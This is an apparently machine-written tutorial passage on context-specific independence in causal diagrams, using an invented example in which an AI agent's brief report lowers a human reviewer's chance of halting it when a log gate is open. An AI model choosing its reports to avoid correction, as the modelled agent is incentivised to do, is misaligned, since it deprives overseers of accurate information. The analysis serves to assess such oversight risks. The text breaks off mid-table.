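# Context-specific independence in modeling when an AI's actions matter to outcomes

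## The question and the concepts it needs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from variable X to variable Y means that X may directly influence Y. AI safety researchers draw such graphs to work out what an AI system can affect and whether it would gain anything by doing so. They are particularly concerned with how the system's actions affect its own oversight, for instance a reviewer's decision to halt it. An arrow from the action to that decision means that influence is possible, but does not show when. The graph would be the same whether the action might sway the reviewer on every run or only on the one run in five when a safeguard is off.

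A correctly drawn causal diagram can include an arrow from one variable to another even if the first affects the second only in some cases, because the standard definitions of an arrow require no more than that. Pearl (2009), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, writes that an arrow "merely indicates the possibility of causal connection", while a missing arrow is a claim of zero influence. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, draw an arrow from A to B when A influences B "under some fixed setting of the other variables". Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) follow a similar rule for epidemiology in *Causal Diagrams*, drawing an arrow if they suspect a direct effect on at least one individual in the population, or are unwilling to assume that there is none.

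Circumstances matter to the safety question too. The shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down on request, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) ties the first two requirements to specific circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different ones. It also discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's model of Shutdown-Influencing States. In such a state, a shutdown button is pressed with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that probability to f or raise it to h. Thornley stipulates that the agent is in a state of this kind, but anyone assessing a real system must find out which states are.

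Context-specific independence (CSI) means, roughly, that two variables are independent when certain other variables take particular values, though perhaps not otherwise. A context is an assignment of values to some variables, such as "gate = sealed".

### A report and its reviewer

An invented example, the review example, will serve for illustration throughout. Its numbers describe no real system.

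An AI agent finishes a task and writes a report on it. A human reviewer then decides whether to halt the agent or let it continue. The work sometimes contains a hidden fault that the reviewer wants to catch. A gate determines what the reviewer reads. When the gate is sealed, the reviewer works from independent logs that the agent cannot alter. When it is open, the reviewer relies on the agent's report.

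Each of these things becomes a random variable, meaning a quantity that takes one of several values, with a probability for each:

- F, the fault, is present with probability 0.2.
- G, the gate, is sealed with probability 0.8 and otherwise open. F and G are independent: the chance of a fault is 0.2 whichever way the gate stands.
- A, the report, is full or brief. The agent chooses.
- O, the review outcome, is halt or continue.
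- U, the agent's utility, is 1 if the outcome is continue and 0 if it is halt.

The outcome depends on three other variables, so its probabilities need a conditional probability table, which lists the chance of each value of a variable for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. For O the table is this:

| Gate | Report | P(halt) with a fault | P(halt) without a fault |
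|---|---|---|---|
| sealed | full | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| sealed | brief | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| open | full | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| open | brief | 0.3 | 0.05 |

A reviewer who reads a full report is as likely to halt as one who reads the logs. A reviewer who has only a brief report is much less likely to halt, especially when there is something to find. Three of the four rows are identical, and a causal graph cannot represent this repetition.

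### The graph and the independences it encodes

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of variables connected by arrows, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. Every variable reachable from X by following arrows is a descendant of X. The review example has four arrows: F → O, G → O, A → O and O → U.

The diagram's missing arrows matter too. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, an early full statement of the approach, locates a diagram's substantive assumptions in the links it lacks. For example, we assume that the agent cannot unseal the gate by anything it writes, so there is no arrow from A to G. We also leave out an arrow from A to U, which means the agent cares about its report only for its effect on the outcome of the review. Both assumptions could be false of a real system, and specifying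 the table for O carefully would not correct the error.

Given the graph, the probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

P(F, G, A, O, U) = P(F) × P(G) × P(A) × P(O | F, G, A) × P(U | O)

The vertical bar means "given". A graph together with probabilities that multiply up in this way is a Bayesian network.

Which variables does the graph make independent? The test is d-separation, and it works on paths, which are chains of arrows followed in either direction. Take a set Z of variables whose values someone has observed. Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

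1. The path passes through a variable in Z where the arrows do not collide, as in X → W → Y or X ← W → Y with W in Z.
2. The path passes through a collider, a variable where two arrowheads meet, as in X → W ← Y, and neither W nor any descendant of W is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph.

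In the second case, an observation makes two independent variables dependent. Pearl's 2009 survey illustrates this with two independent coins. Once a witness testifies that at least one of them shows a tail, the coins become dependent, because a head on one guarantees a tail on the other. The fault and the gate behave the same way. The only path between them is F → O ← G, which is blocked at the collider O unless someone observes O or U. Once we know that the report is brief and the reviewer halts, the gate's state is evidence about the fault. The probability of a fault is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, if the gate was sealed, and 0.06/0.10, or 0.60, if it was open.

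With a full report, however, the same calculation gives 0.69 for both positions of the gate. F and G are still independent after the halt, even though d-separation fails. This does not contradict the test, because the condition that links graphs to probabilities is sufficient for independence but not necessary (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Here the extra independence comes from a context, "report = full", in which the gate makes no difference to the outcome. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1996) states the general limitation that a network's structure captures only the independences that hold for every assignment of values to the observed variables.

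### Decisions and utilities

So far the report has been a variable like any other. To model an agent that chooses it, the graph needs different kinds of node. An influence diagram has decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) requires the arrows to reflect the causal structure of the environment, and calls the result a causal influence diagram. An arrow into a decision node means that, before acting, the agent observes the variable the arrow comes from. A decision node has no probability table until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that picks an action, perhaps at random, for each thing the agent might observe. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of the utility nodes.

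In an introductory example from Hammond and colleagues, Mr Jones sees whether it is raining and then decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. Rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is a decision node, and the greenness of the grass is a utility node. The grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, so it is optimal for Mr Jones to turn the sprinkler on when it is dry. In the context where it rains, his decision has no effect on the utility, but the diagram still has an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass.

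In the review example, A is the decision node, U is the utility node, and F, G and O are chance nodes. No arrow enters A, so the agent writes without seeing the fault or the gate. An arrow from G to A would represent an agent that checks the gate first. The same coarseness limits what such diagrams can show about incentives. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis can only distinguish an agent with an incentive to respond to something from an agent with none.

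### Interventions and structural functions

Seeing a variable take a value is different from making it take that value. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller sprinkler model that leaves out the rain. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. If the sprinkler is on, the grass is certain to be green, and if it is off, the grass is green with probability 0.3. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.3 to 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. But painting the grass green gives no evidence about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.3.

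The do-operator marks the difference. P(O | do(A = brief)) is the distribution of the outcome when something outside the model sets the report to brief, whatever would normally have determined it. Computing it means deleting the factor for A from the product above, replacing A with "brief" in the other factors, and leaving those factors otherwise unchanged. On the graph, the same operation removes every arrow into A.

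Structural functions describe the mechanism in more detail than a probability table does. Each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and of an exogenous variable, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, with the equation Flame = Gas level × Igniter. The flame follows the gas level when someone presses the igniter (Igniter = 1) and is off at every gas level when no one does (Igniter = 0). Gas level is still a parent of Flame, because it makes a difference at some setting of the other variables. The equation therefore shows something the graph doesn't, which is that the gas level affects the flame only if someone presses the igniter.

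Pruning the graph more strictly does not recover the information. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) distinguishes the dependencies a graph permits from those a particular model's functions use, and calls a model exact when the two coincide, so that the graph has no idle arrows. (The paper's main result is a machine-checked proof that replacing a variable's function with a constant removes the same dependencies as deleting the arrows into it. In the chain A → B → C, with C equal to twice B, setting B to 7 gives C = 14 and leaves A unchanged.) Under the paper's definition, a function depends on a variable if changing that variable alone can change the result for at least one setting of everything else. The grill model is exact by this definition, and so is the review example, since the report matters when the gate is open. An exact model can therefore still have arrows that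 are idle most of the time.

One possible structural function for the review outcome uses a number e, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that represents how lenient the reviewer is that day. The reviewer halts if e is below the entry in the table. With a fault and an open gate, a reviewer whose e is between 0.3 and 0.9 halts after a full report and continues after a brief one, so the report determines the outcome. With a sealed gate, the report makes no difference for any value of e. Other functions would yield the same table, because the table specifies only how often each outcome occurs, not what would have happened on a given run if the report had been different.

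### The average and the two contexts

The effect of the report on the review is now a matter of arithmetic. Since nothing influences A, the chance of a halt when the agent writes a given report is the table entry averaged over the fault, and then over the gate if the gate is unknown:

- sealed, either report: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- open, full report: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- open, brief report: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10
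- gate unknown, full report: 0.26
- gate unknown, brief report: 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.228

On average, a brief report lowers the chance of a halt by 0.032 and raises the agent's expected utility from 0.74 to 0.772. The report lowers the chance of a halt by 0.16 on one run out of five and has no effect on the other four, though the average alone would suggest a slight effect on every run.

The average effect is 0.2 × 0.16, the frequency of the open context multiplied by the effect in that context. Suzuki and colleagues note that an overall effect is a weighted average of conditional effects, and that this has to be shown by calculation because a DAG cannot express it. The weights can distort a safety assessment. If engineers improve the gate so that it is sealed 99% of the time, the average effect falls to 0.0016, a twentieth of what it was, but the agent's effect when the gate is open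 is still 0.16.

Even that figure is an average over runs with and without a fault. When the gate is open, a brief report cuts the chance of a halt from 0.9 to 0.3 if a fault is present, and from 0.1 to 0.05 if not. "Gate = open and fault = present" is also a context. It occurs on 4% of runs, and those are the runs where the reviewer is most needed and a brief report does the most harm.

Past records may not show any of these effects correctly. Suppose the agent could see the gate in earlier runs and wrote a brief report exactly when it was open. In the records, reviewers halted after 10% of brief reports and 26% of full ones, a gap of 0.16. Treating that gap as the effect of making every report brief would overstate that effect by a factor of five.

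## What context-specific independence is and how to test for it

Ordinary conditional independence cannot express the fact that the report in the review example matters only when the gate is open. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z)

for every combination of values with P(Y, Z) > 0. Someone who already knows Z learns nothing about X from Y, and this has to be so whatever value Z takes. A single exception makes the statement false, however rare the exception is.

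Boutilier and colleagues define context-specific independence by splitting the evidence in two. Z is still a set of variables that may take any values. C is a further set of variables, and c assigns a particular value to each of them. X and Y are independent given Z in the context c if

P(X | Y, Z, c) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0.

The usual shorthand is X ⊥ Y | Z, c. If C is empty, this is ordinary conditional independence. Ordinary independence given Z and C together holds exactly when the context-specific independence holds for every possible assignment c.

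Let O be the outcome and A the report, with Z = F and the context "gate = sealed". The two sealed rows of the review table are the same, so O ⊥ A | F, G = sealed. The two open rows differ, so the ordinary conditional independence O ⊥ A | F, G does not hold. Such cases are common outside AI. *Structure Learning for Bayesian Networks over Labeled DAGs* (Hyttinen, Pensar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of income, which is independent of the weather for a clerk but not for a farmer. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) uses the example of an antibiotic whose dose affects the number of bacteria unless a mutation has made them resistant.

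The condition P(Y, Z, c) > 0 means the equation only has to hold for values that occur with positive probability. If the agent always writes a brief report, A never varies, so the equation holds trivially and O is independent of A in every context, including the open gate. But we can't learn from this what the reviewer would have done with a full report. For the rest of this section, we assume the agent writes each kind of report some of the time, without looking at the gate.

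### Local and non-local statements

Some context-specific independences can be checked from a single probability table. These are the local ones, in which a variable is independent of one of its parents in a context that sets the values of other parents. The independence holds if, in the rows of the table that match the context, changing that parent while holding the remaining parents fixed never changes the variable's probabilities.

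The comparison has to be made row by row, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose the last row of the review table (open gate, brief report) gave the chance of a halt as 0.5 with a fault and 0.2 without one. Averaged over the fault, the chance of a halt would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, the same as after a full report. O and A would then be independent given an open gate, even though a brief report made the reviewer miss faults and raise false alarms.

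Non-local statements concern variables that don't all appear in a single table. An example is whether the agent's utility depends on its report when the gate is sealed. U has only O as a parent, so neither the table for U nor the table for O contains the answer. Multiplying out the whole joint distribution would give it, but that distribution has 32 combinations of values here and would have more than a billion with 30 binary variables. Boutilier and colleagues wanted a test that uses only the graph and the local statements.

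### CSI-separation

Their test, CSI-separation, turns the problem into one that d-separation can handle. To ask whether X and Y are independent given Z in the context c:

1. Find the vacuous edges. For each arrow, look at the table of the variable it points to, in the rows that agree with c. If the parent at the arrow's tail makes no difference in any of those rows, the edge is vacuous in c.
2. Delete the vacuous edges. What remains is the context-specific graph for c.
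3. Test whether Z and C together d-separate X from Y in that graph.

For the question about utility, the context is "gate = sealed", X is A, Y is U, and Z is empty. The two sealed rows of the table for O are identical, so A → O is vacuous. F → O stays because a fault raises the chance of a halt from 0.1 to 0.9, and O → U stays because the outcome determines the utility. With A → O removed, no arrow touches A, so there is no path from A to U and U ⊥ A | G = sealed. When the gate is open, A → O remains and the path A → O → U is open, so the test does not separate A from U.

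The same procedure shows that fault and gate are independent after a full report and a halt, which d-separation alone missed. When the report is full, the edge G → O is vacuous, and deleting it removes the only path between F and G, so F ⊥ G | O, A = full. When the report is brief, the edge stays, and observing the collider O connects F and G.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that the test is sound (their Theorem 2.4), meaning that if it separates two variables, they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph and the local statements. The answer can still be wrong if the graph or the local statements are wrong. For example, if the reviewer glances at the report even when the gate is sealed, A → O is not vacuous, and a user who deletes it will get a wrong answer.

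### A blocked path that the test misses

A failed test is harder to interpret because Boutilier and colleagues' Theorem 2.5 is false as stated, as an example with four variables shows. The theorem says that, for any graph and any set of local statements, some distribution fits them both and contains no independences except those that CSI-separation finds. If that were true, a failed test would always mean that dependence is possible.

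Let L be a common cause of X and Y (X ← L → Y), and let S be a switch that is independent of L and also a parent of both. The edge L → X is vacuous when S = 0, and L → Y is vacuous when S = 1. For example, suppose L is a fair coin toss. When S = 0, Y copies L and X is a separate coin toss. When S = 1, X copies L and Y is the separate toss.

We run the test in each context. With S = 0, deleting L → X leaves X connected to Y only through S, which is observed, so X ⊥ Y | S = 0. With S = 1, deleting L → Y gives X ⊥ Y | S = 1. L affects only one of X and Y in each context, so it cannot make them vary together within either context. S has no other values, so X ⊥ Y | S in every distribution with this structure.

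We can also test X ⊥ Y | S directly, with S among the observed variables and an empty context. L affects X for one value of S and Y for the other, so neither edge from L is vacuous and both stay in the graph. The path X ← L → Y is therefore open, and the test finds no separation. Since the independence always holds, the distribution required by Theorem 2.5 cannot exist. Requiring a non-empty context wouldn't help, because the test fails in the same way if we add an unrelated coin to the model and put "coin = heads" in the context.

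D-separation can treat a path as open when it isn't, because it checks the path's edges one at a time. Each edge is active in some circumstances, but the path is open only if all its edges are active in the same circumstances.

Hyttinen and colleagues have a version in which the question never mentions the switch. X influences M, M influences Y, and S is a parent of both M and Y. The edge X → M is vacuous when S = 0 and M → Y is vacuous when S = 1. It works like an airlock whose two doors are never open together. In Hyttinen and colleagues' numbers, S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tables are these:

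| S | P(M = 0) | P(Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 for either value of X | 0.1 if M = 0, 0.2 if M = 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 if X = 0, 0.6 if X = 1 | 0.6 for either value of M |

Whatever X is, the chance that Y = 0 is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.19 when S = 0, and 0.6 when S = 1. Averaging over S gives 0.395 for both values of X, so X and Y are independent with nothing observed. CSI-separation, which in this case is the same as d-separation in the full graph, does not detect this independence because of the path X → M → Y.

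In later work, Hyttinen and colleagues therefore call the test a sufficient condition only, and Tikka and colleagues add that in practice it misses many of the independences that matter. For someone assessing an AI system, this error is at least in the cautious direction, because the test may flag an influence that is absent but, given correct tables, will not miss one that is present.

### Repairing the test with cases

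We can fix this failure with the same argument that exposed it, by splitting into cases, testing each one, and combining the results. Tikka and colleagues automate this for two-valued variables. To test whether X and Y are independent, their procedure first checks whether the independence is one of the given local statements, then tries CSI-separation. If both fail, it looks for a set of additional variables such that X and Y are independent for each assignment of values to that set. It groups assignments that produce the same context-specific graph so that it tests each graph only once.

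When S influences both X and Y, they can be independent in each case but still vary together overall because S varies. The procedure therefore drops the case variables only if they are independent of X (unconditionally or given Y) or of Y (unconditionally or given X). In the airlock, S is independent of X because they meet only at the collider M and its descendant Y, so the procedure can go from X ⊥ Y | S to X ⊥ Y. Checking whether the case variables can be dropped may itself require splitting into cases, so the procedure calls itself, using each variable at most once along any line of argument.

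Another graph from Hyttinen and colleagues shows what goes wrong without the extra condition. X and Y have the same two parents, switches S and T, and each of the four edges is vacuous for one value of the other switch. In a simple model with this structure, S and T are fair coin flips, X is 1 exactly when both switches are 1, and Y is 1 exactly when both are 0. If we fix the switches at any of their four combinations and delete the vacuous edges, no path connects X and Y. But X and Y are dependent. Each is 1 in a quarter of runs, so if they were independent, both would be 1 in a sixteenth of runs, and that never happens.

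Hyttinen and colleagues also prove a partial converse to soundness. If a path between X and Y is open in the context-specific graph for at least one complete assignment of values, then X and Y are dependent in some distribution with that structure, so the structure alone does not guarantee independence. When every complete assignment closes all the paths but CSI-separation fails, neither result applies, and X and Y may be independent, as in the airlock example, or dependent, as in the example with two switches.

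### Rules for deriving one independence from others

Reasoning by cases is one instance of a wider logic for deriving new context-specific independences from known ones. *Decomposable context-specific models* (Alexandr, Duarte and Vill, 2022) lists seven rules for doing this, taken from *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data* (Duarte and Solus, 2021). Every statement in the table may also include a shared context c.

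| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y given Z | Y ⊥ X given Z |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ {Y, W} given Z | X ⊥ Y given Z |
| Weak union | X ⊥ {Y, W} given Z | X ⊥ Y given {Z, W} |
| Contraction | X ⊥ Y given {Z, W}, and X ⊥ W given Z | X ⊥ {Y, W} given Z |
| Intersection | X ⊥ Y given {Z, W}, and X ⊥ W given {Z, Y} | X ⊥ {Y, W} given Z |
| Specialization | X ⊥ Y given {Z, W} | X ⊥ Y given Z and W = w, for any value w |
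| Absorption | X ⊥ Y given Z and W = w, for every value w | X ⊥ Y given {Z, W} |

The rules from symmetry through intersection carry over from ordinary conditional independence. Intersection also requires every combination of values to have positive probability, which Alexandr and colleagues assume. The two new rules, specialization and absorption, are the only ones that change the context. Specialization moves a variable into the context by fixing its value. Absorption moves it back out, provided the independence holds for all its values.

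In the airlock example, X ⊥ Y follows from these rules in three steps. CSI-separation gives X ⊥ Y | S = 0 and X ⊥ Y | S = 1, which absorption combines into X ⊥ Y | S. Ordinary d-separation gives X ⊥ S, and contraction combines this with X ⊥ Y | S to get X ⊥ {Y, S}. Decomposition then gives X ⊥ Y.

The seven rules do not produce every valid conclusion. Alexandr and colleagues discuss, for a different purpose, two statements that show this: X₁ is independent of the pair {X₂, X₃}, and X₂ ⊥ X₃ when X₁ = 0. By the first statement, the pair has the same joint distribution when X₁ = 1 as when X₁ = 0, so X₂ and X₃ are also independent when X₁ = 1. None of the rules allows this transfer from one context to another, because absorption requires the independence to hold for every value of X₁.

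Alexandr and colleagues describe finding everything that follows from a model's local statements as an important open problem. They solve it for balanced CStrees, a restricted class of staged trees.

### Why the general question is hard

For ordinary independence, checking whether a graph implies a given statement takes time proportional to the size of the graph, as *First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) notes. The corresponding problem for context-specific independence is much harder. In *A logical approach to context-specific independence*, Corander, Hyttinen and colleagues (2019) consider a graph whose edges are labeled with the contexts in which they have no effect. They prove that deciding which independences follow from such a graph is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as establishing that a logical formula has no solution.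 No method can solve this problem in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP.

The proof extends the airlock example to a longer chain. It starts with a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is true or false. The formula has a solution if some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The proof then builds a chain of variables Y₀ → Y₁ → … → Yₖ with one link per clause, and represents each letter by a coin flip. A link is vacuous exactly when the coins violate its clause, so influence can travel from Y₀ to Yₖ only when the coins satisfy the whole formula. The structure therefore guarantees that Y₀ and Yₖ are independent given the coins precisely when the formula has no solution.

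The test is hard only because it must cover every context. Once someone fixes every coin, it is easy to delete the vacuous links and see whether the chain is broken. But thirty coins have more than a billion settings, and showing that influence never gets through requires ruling out all of them, by brute force or by a clever argument, whereas a single setting is enough to show that it can. An engineer with one gate and one reviewer will never notice this problem, which arises when many safeguards interact and the claim is that some combination of them always blocks the path.

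This result applies to independences that follow from a labelled graph. The problem is harder still for an arbitrary list of independence statements. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) shows that deciding whether one ordinary independence follows from a list of others is co-NEXPTIME-hard, even if all variables have two values, so provably no polynomial-time method exists. Ordinary independences are context-specific ones with an empty context, so deciding whether a context-specific independence follows from an arbitrary list of others is at least as hard.

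Some rules fall between the quick test and the intractable question: they are correct but may not find every independence. Corander and colleagues extend the standard rules for ordinary independence to labelled graphs and prove the extension sound. According to Hyttinen and colleagues, these rules do derive the independence in the airlock.

### Partial and local independence

A probability table can contain regularities that context-specific independence does not cover. *Staged Trees and Asymmetry-Labeled DAGs* (Varando, Carli and Leonelli, 2021) describes two more general notions, partial and local independence. *Context-Specific Causal Discovery for Categorical Data Using Staged Trees* (2021) uses the same classification.

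X is partially independent of Y in a context if changes in Y make no difference to X as long as Y stays within some subset of its values. If the subset contains every value of Y, this is context-specific independence. Partial independence is useful only when Y has at least three values, because if Y has two, any smaller subset has at most one value and leaves nothing to compare. Suppose the agent in the review example could also submit no report, and a reviewer with an open gate treated a missing report the same as a brief one. The outcome would then be independent of the report within the set {brief, none}, but a full report would still change it. "The report is brief or missing" is an event, not a context, because it does not assign the report a particular value.

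Local independence is more general again, and has nothing to do with the local statements that CSI-separation starts from. It holds whenever two rows of a table happen to give the same probabilities, whether or not the rows have anything in common. Varando and colleagues find all these patterns in a model they fitted to records of the people aboard the Titanic:

- Age is independent of sex and survival among the crew, which is a context-specific independence.
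- The split between men and women is the same in first and second class, though not in every class, which is a partial independence.
- Women in third class had the same probability of survival as men in first class, which is a local independence.

The review table has a pair of rows like the last example. "Sealed gate, brief report" and "open gate, full report" differ in both variables but give the same chances of a halt. Two context-specific independences explain the match. The report makes no difference when the gate is sealed, and the gate makes no difference when the report is full, so both rows equal a third, "sealed gate, full report". Hyttinen and colleagues use this kind of link as a criterion. When two rows differ in both of two binary parents, vacuous edges can explain their equality only if the rows also equal a third that shares one parent's value with each. Raising the entry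 for a sealed gate, a full report and a fault from 0.9 to 0.95 breaks the link. The original two rows still match, but neither the report nor the gate is irrelevant in any context that fixes only the other. CSI-separation cannot use the match, because there is no edge to delete in either context.

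## Ways to represent context-specific independence

The probability table for the review outcome has eight entries, one for each combination of fault, gate and report, but only four different values: 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05. Rows with the same value could share one number. *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) observes that the compact alternatives to a table all sort its rows into groups and give each group a single probability distribution. They differ in which groupings they permit, and therefore in which independences a modeller can read from them.

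We compare the forms below by how many numbers each needs for O. The rest of the model needs three numbers in every form, one each for F, G and A. U needs none because the outcome determines it.

### Trees

Boutilier and colleagues concentrate on tree-structured tables. Each node of the tree tests one parent, each branch stands for a value of that parent, and each leaf holds a probability. Here is a tree for O that tests the gate first:

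- gate sealed
  - fault: 0.9
  - no fault: 0.1
- gate open
  - report full
    - fault: 0.9
    - no fault: 0.1
  - report brief
    - fault: 0.3
    - no fault: 0.05

The tree has six leaves where the table has eight entries, because the tree does not test the report under the sealed branch. The saving grows with the number of safeguards. If there were ten gates in a row and the report mattered only when all ten were open, the table would have 4,096 entries, while a tree that tests the gates one after another would have 24 leaves.

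With a tree, we can find vacuous edges without comparing rows. A path from the root to a leaf is consistent with a context if none of its branches contradicts the context. If a parent appears on no consistent path, its edge is vacuous in that context (Boutilier and colleagues, Theorem 3.2). In the context "gate = sealed", the two consistent paths test only the gate and the fault, so A → O is vacuous.

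The test can miss independences, though. When the report is full, G → O is also vacuous, but the tree doesn't show this because the gate is at the root and so appears on every path. Moving the report to the root reveals this independence but hides the other one. No tree for O reveals both, because even if the fault is at the root, each half of the tree must test either the gate or the report before the other.

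Boutilier and colleagues give an example of the same problem, in which equal numbers at different leaves make a parent irrelevant but the order of the tests in the tree hides this. By their Theorem 3.3, the test can fail only in this way, because if a parent appears on a consistent path, some choice of numbers at the leaves would make its edge matter. The test therefore finds every vacuous edge that the shape of the tree guarantees, and misses only edges that are vacuous because of the particular numbers.

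### Rules and CStrees

A tree has to begin with the same test for every row. Poole and Zhang (2003), in *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference*, drop this requirement and write the table as a set of rules, exactly one of which must apply to each row. Each rule applies in a "parent context", a context that makes the variable independent of everything else that precedes it. In their main example, six numbers replace a table of sixteen. They also note that a new parent doubles the size of a table but may add only one rule if it matters in a single context.

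Rules can be more economical than trees. Poole and Zhang give five contexts over three true-or-false variables a, b and c:

- a and b
- c but not a
- neither b nor c
- a and c but not b
- b but neither a nor c

Every row falls under exactly one of the five rules, but no variable appears in all five. Whichever variable a tree tests first, it splits a rule that doesn't mention that variable, and the tree ends up with six leaves.

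For the review outcome, rules need as many numbers as the tree. "Gate = sealed" and "report = full" would both make good contexts, but they overlap when both hold. Since only one rule may apply to each row, a modeller has to narrow one of them, which again takes six numbers. Poole and Zhang considered allowing arbitrary logical formulas, such as "sealed or full", in place of contexts. They decided against it because every calculation would then involve theorem proving, and they doubted that the savings would justify the effort.

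CStrees represent the same groupings using an event tree, which sets out everything that can happen, one variable at a time. The variables need not be in time order; *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) describes the order as conceptual. For F, G, A and O in that order, the tree has 15 branching nodes and 16 leaves. Nodes whose next step has the same probabilities form a stage, and drawings show them in the same colour. Duarte and Solus call the tree a CStree if each stage consists of all the nodes at its level that agree with some context. These contexts give the same groupings as Poole and Zhang's parent contexts, so specifying O still takes six numbers.

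CStrees add a description in ordinary graphs. Duarte and Solus show that a CStree is equivalent to a collection of DAGs, one for each of certain minimal contexts. A distribution fits the tree exactly when, in each of these contexts, it satisfies the d-separations of that context's DAG. If we keep the sealed gate as a whole context, the review example has two such graphs. One is the original DAG, with no context fixed, and the other is for "gate = sealed", where F → O → U is a chain and A has no arrows.

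The gain is larger in Duarte and Solus's example with four binary variables. The only DAG that fits connects every pair of variables, so it shows no independence and needs 15 parameters. The CStree needs 11, and three small graphs show its independences.

### Labelled graphs

Pensar and colleagues keep a single DAG and label its edges with contexts. Each label lists the combinations of the other parents' values for which the edge is vacuous. In the review example, A → O has the label "sealed, with or without a fault", G → O has "full, with or without a fault", and F → O has no label.

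This captures both independences at once, because labels may overlap. As the previous section showed, the two independences together link three of the four combinations of gate and report, so those three form one group, "sealed or full", and the fourth combination forms another. Each of these splits by whether there is a fault, which gives four groups with one number each, the fewest possible.

Pensar and colleagues illustrate labels with an older example, in which a guard watches workers, visitors and spies approach a building and notes each person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear a badge and visitors never do, so gender and badge are related only among workers. Adding the label "spy, visitor" to the edge from gender to badge reduces the numbers the model needs from 11 to 9.

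Labels can imply others that the modeller didn't write down. Suppose the written labels say that, in reviews of full reports, the gate makes no difference when there is a fault or when there is none, and the fault makes no difference when the gate is sealed. Then the fault also makes no difference when the gate is open, because each open row equals the sealed row with the same fault status, and the two sealed rows are equal. Someone who checked only the written labels would leave F → O in the graph for "open gate, full report" and might miss an independence.

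A labelled graph is maximal if it contains every such implied entry. Pensar and colleagues prove that two maximal labelled graphs with the same underlying DAG describe the same independences only if their labels are identical. A maximal graph is regular if no label covers every combination of the other parents' values. An edge whose label covers every combination represents no dependence, so the modeller should delete it. The two labels in the review example satisfy both conditions.

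Overlapping labels can save far more than two numbers. For example, a report might reach the reviewer by any of ten routes with two gates each, and lower the chance of a halt only if it is brief and both gates on at least one route are open. A table with the fault, the report and the twenty gates as parents has more than four million rows but only four different values. A labelled graph needs four numbers. A tree, a set of rules or a CStree needs more than 2,000, because any context that guarantees no route is open must specify a sealed gate on each route. There are 1,024 ways to choose one gate per route, and each needs one number with a fault and another without.

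The modeller still has to list the same 1,024 contexts in the label to say when A → O is vacuous. The four numbers are easy to estimate, but the label is too long to check by eye.

### Staged trees

A staged tree is an event tree in which nodes with the same possible next steps may share a colour. Four colours are enough for O, as with the labelled graph. But a staged tree can also represent the partial and local independences that edge labels can't, because nodes may share a colour even when no vacuous edge connects them.

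Cremaschi, Leonelli and Varando (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models*, explain how to read context-specific independence from the colours. The independence holds if the colour stays the same when the context is fixed and the variable in question changes. In the review example, the nodes for a full and a brief report have the same colour whenever the gate is sealed and the fault status is the same. The paper gives less attention to partial and local independences because they are harder to interpret in complex models.

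The main difficulty is drawing the tree. Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of leaves, however few colours the tree has. Varando and colleagues needed 29 branching nodes for the four variables in their Titanic data, and they warn that independences become hard to spot as trees grow. They therefore compress the tree into an asymmetry-labelled DAG, whose edges are coloured by type of dependence (full, context-specific, partial or local). The colour doesn't show which context makes an edge vacuous, so a reader has to go back to the tree to find out.

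The underlying DAG may show few or none of the independences. For the Titanic tree, it connects every pair of variables, so only the colours show independences. According to *Robust learning of staged tree models* (2024), this is usual when the tree is learned from observational data, unless the learning method limits the number of connections. The conversion is still useful for calculation because software for Bayesian networks can process the result.

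### How the forms nest

When the order of the variables is fixed and all arrows point forward, each form in the sequence DAGs, CStrees, labelled graphs and staged trees can represent everything the previous one can, and more. The table gives the grouping that each form permits and an independence that it can represent but the form in the row above cannot.

| Form | Rows that may share a number | What it adds | Numbers for O |
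|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | rows that agree on a fixed set of parents | | 8 |
| CStree | all rows that agree with a context, which may involve different variables for each group | O ⊥ A given F, when the gate is sealed | 6 |
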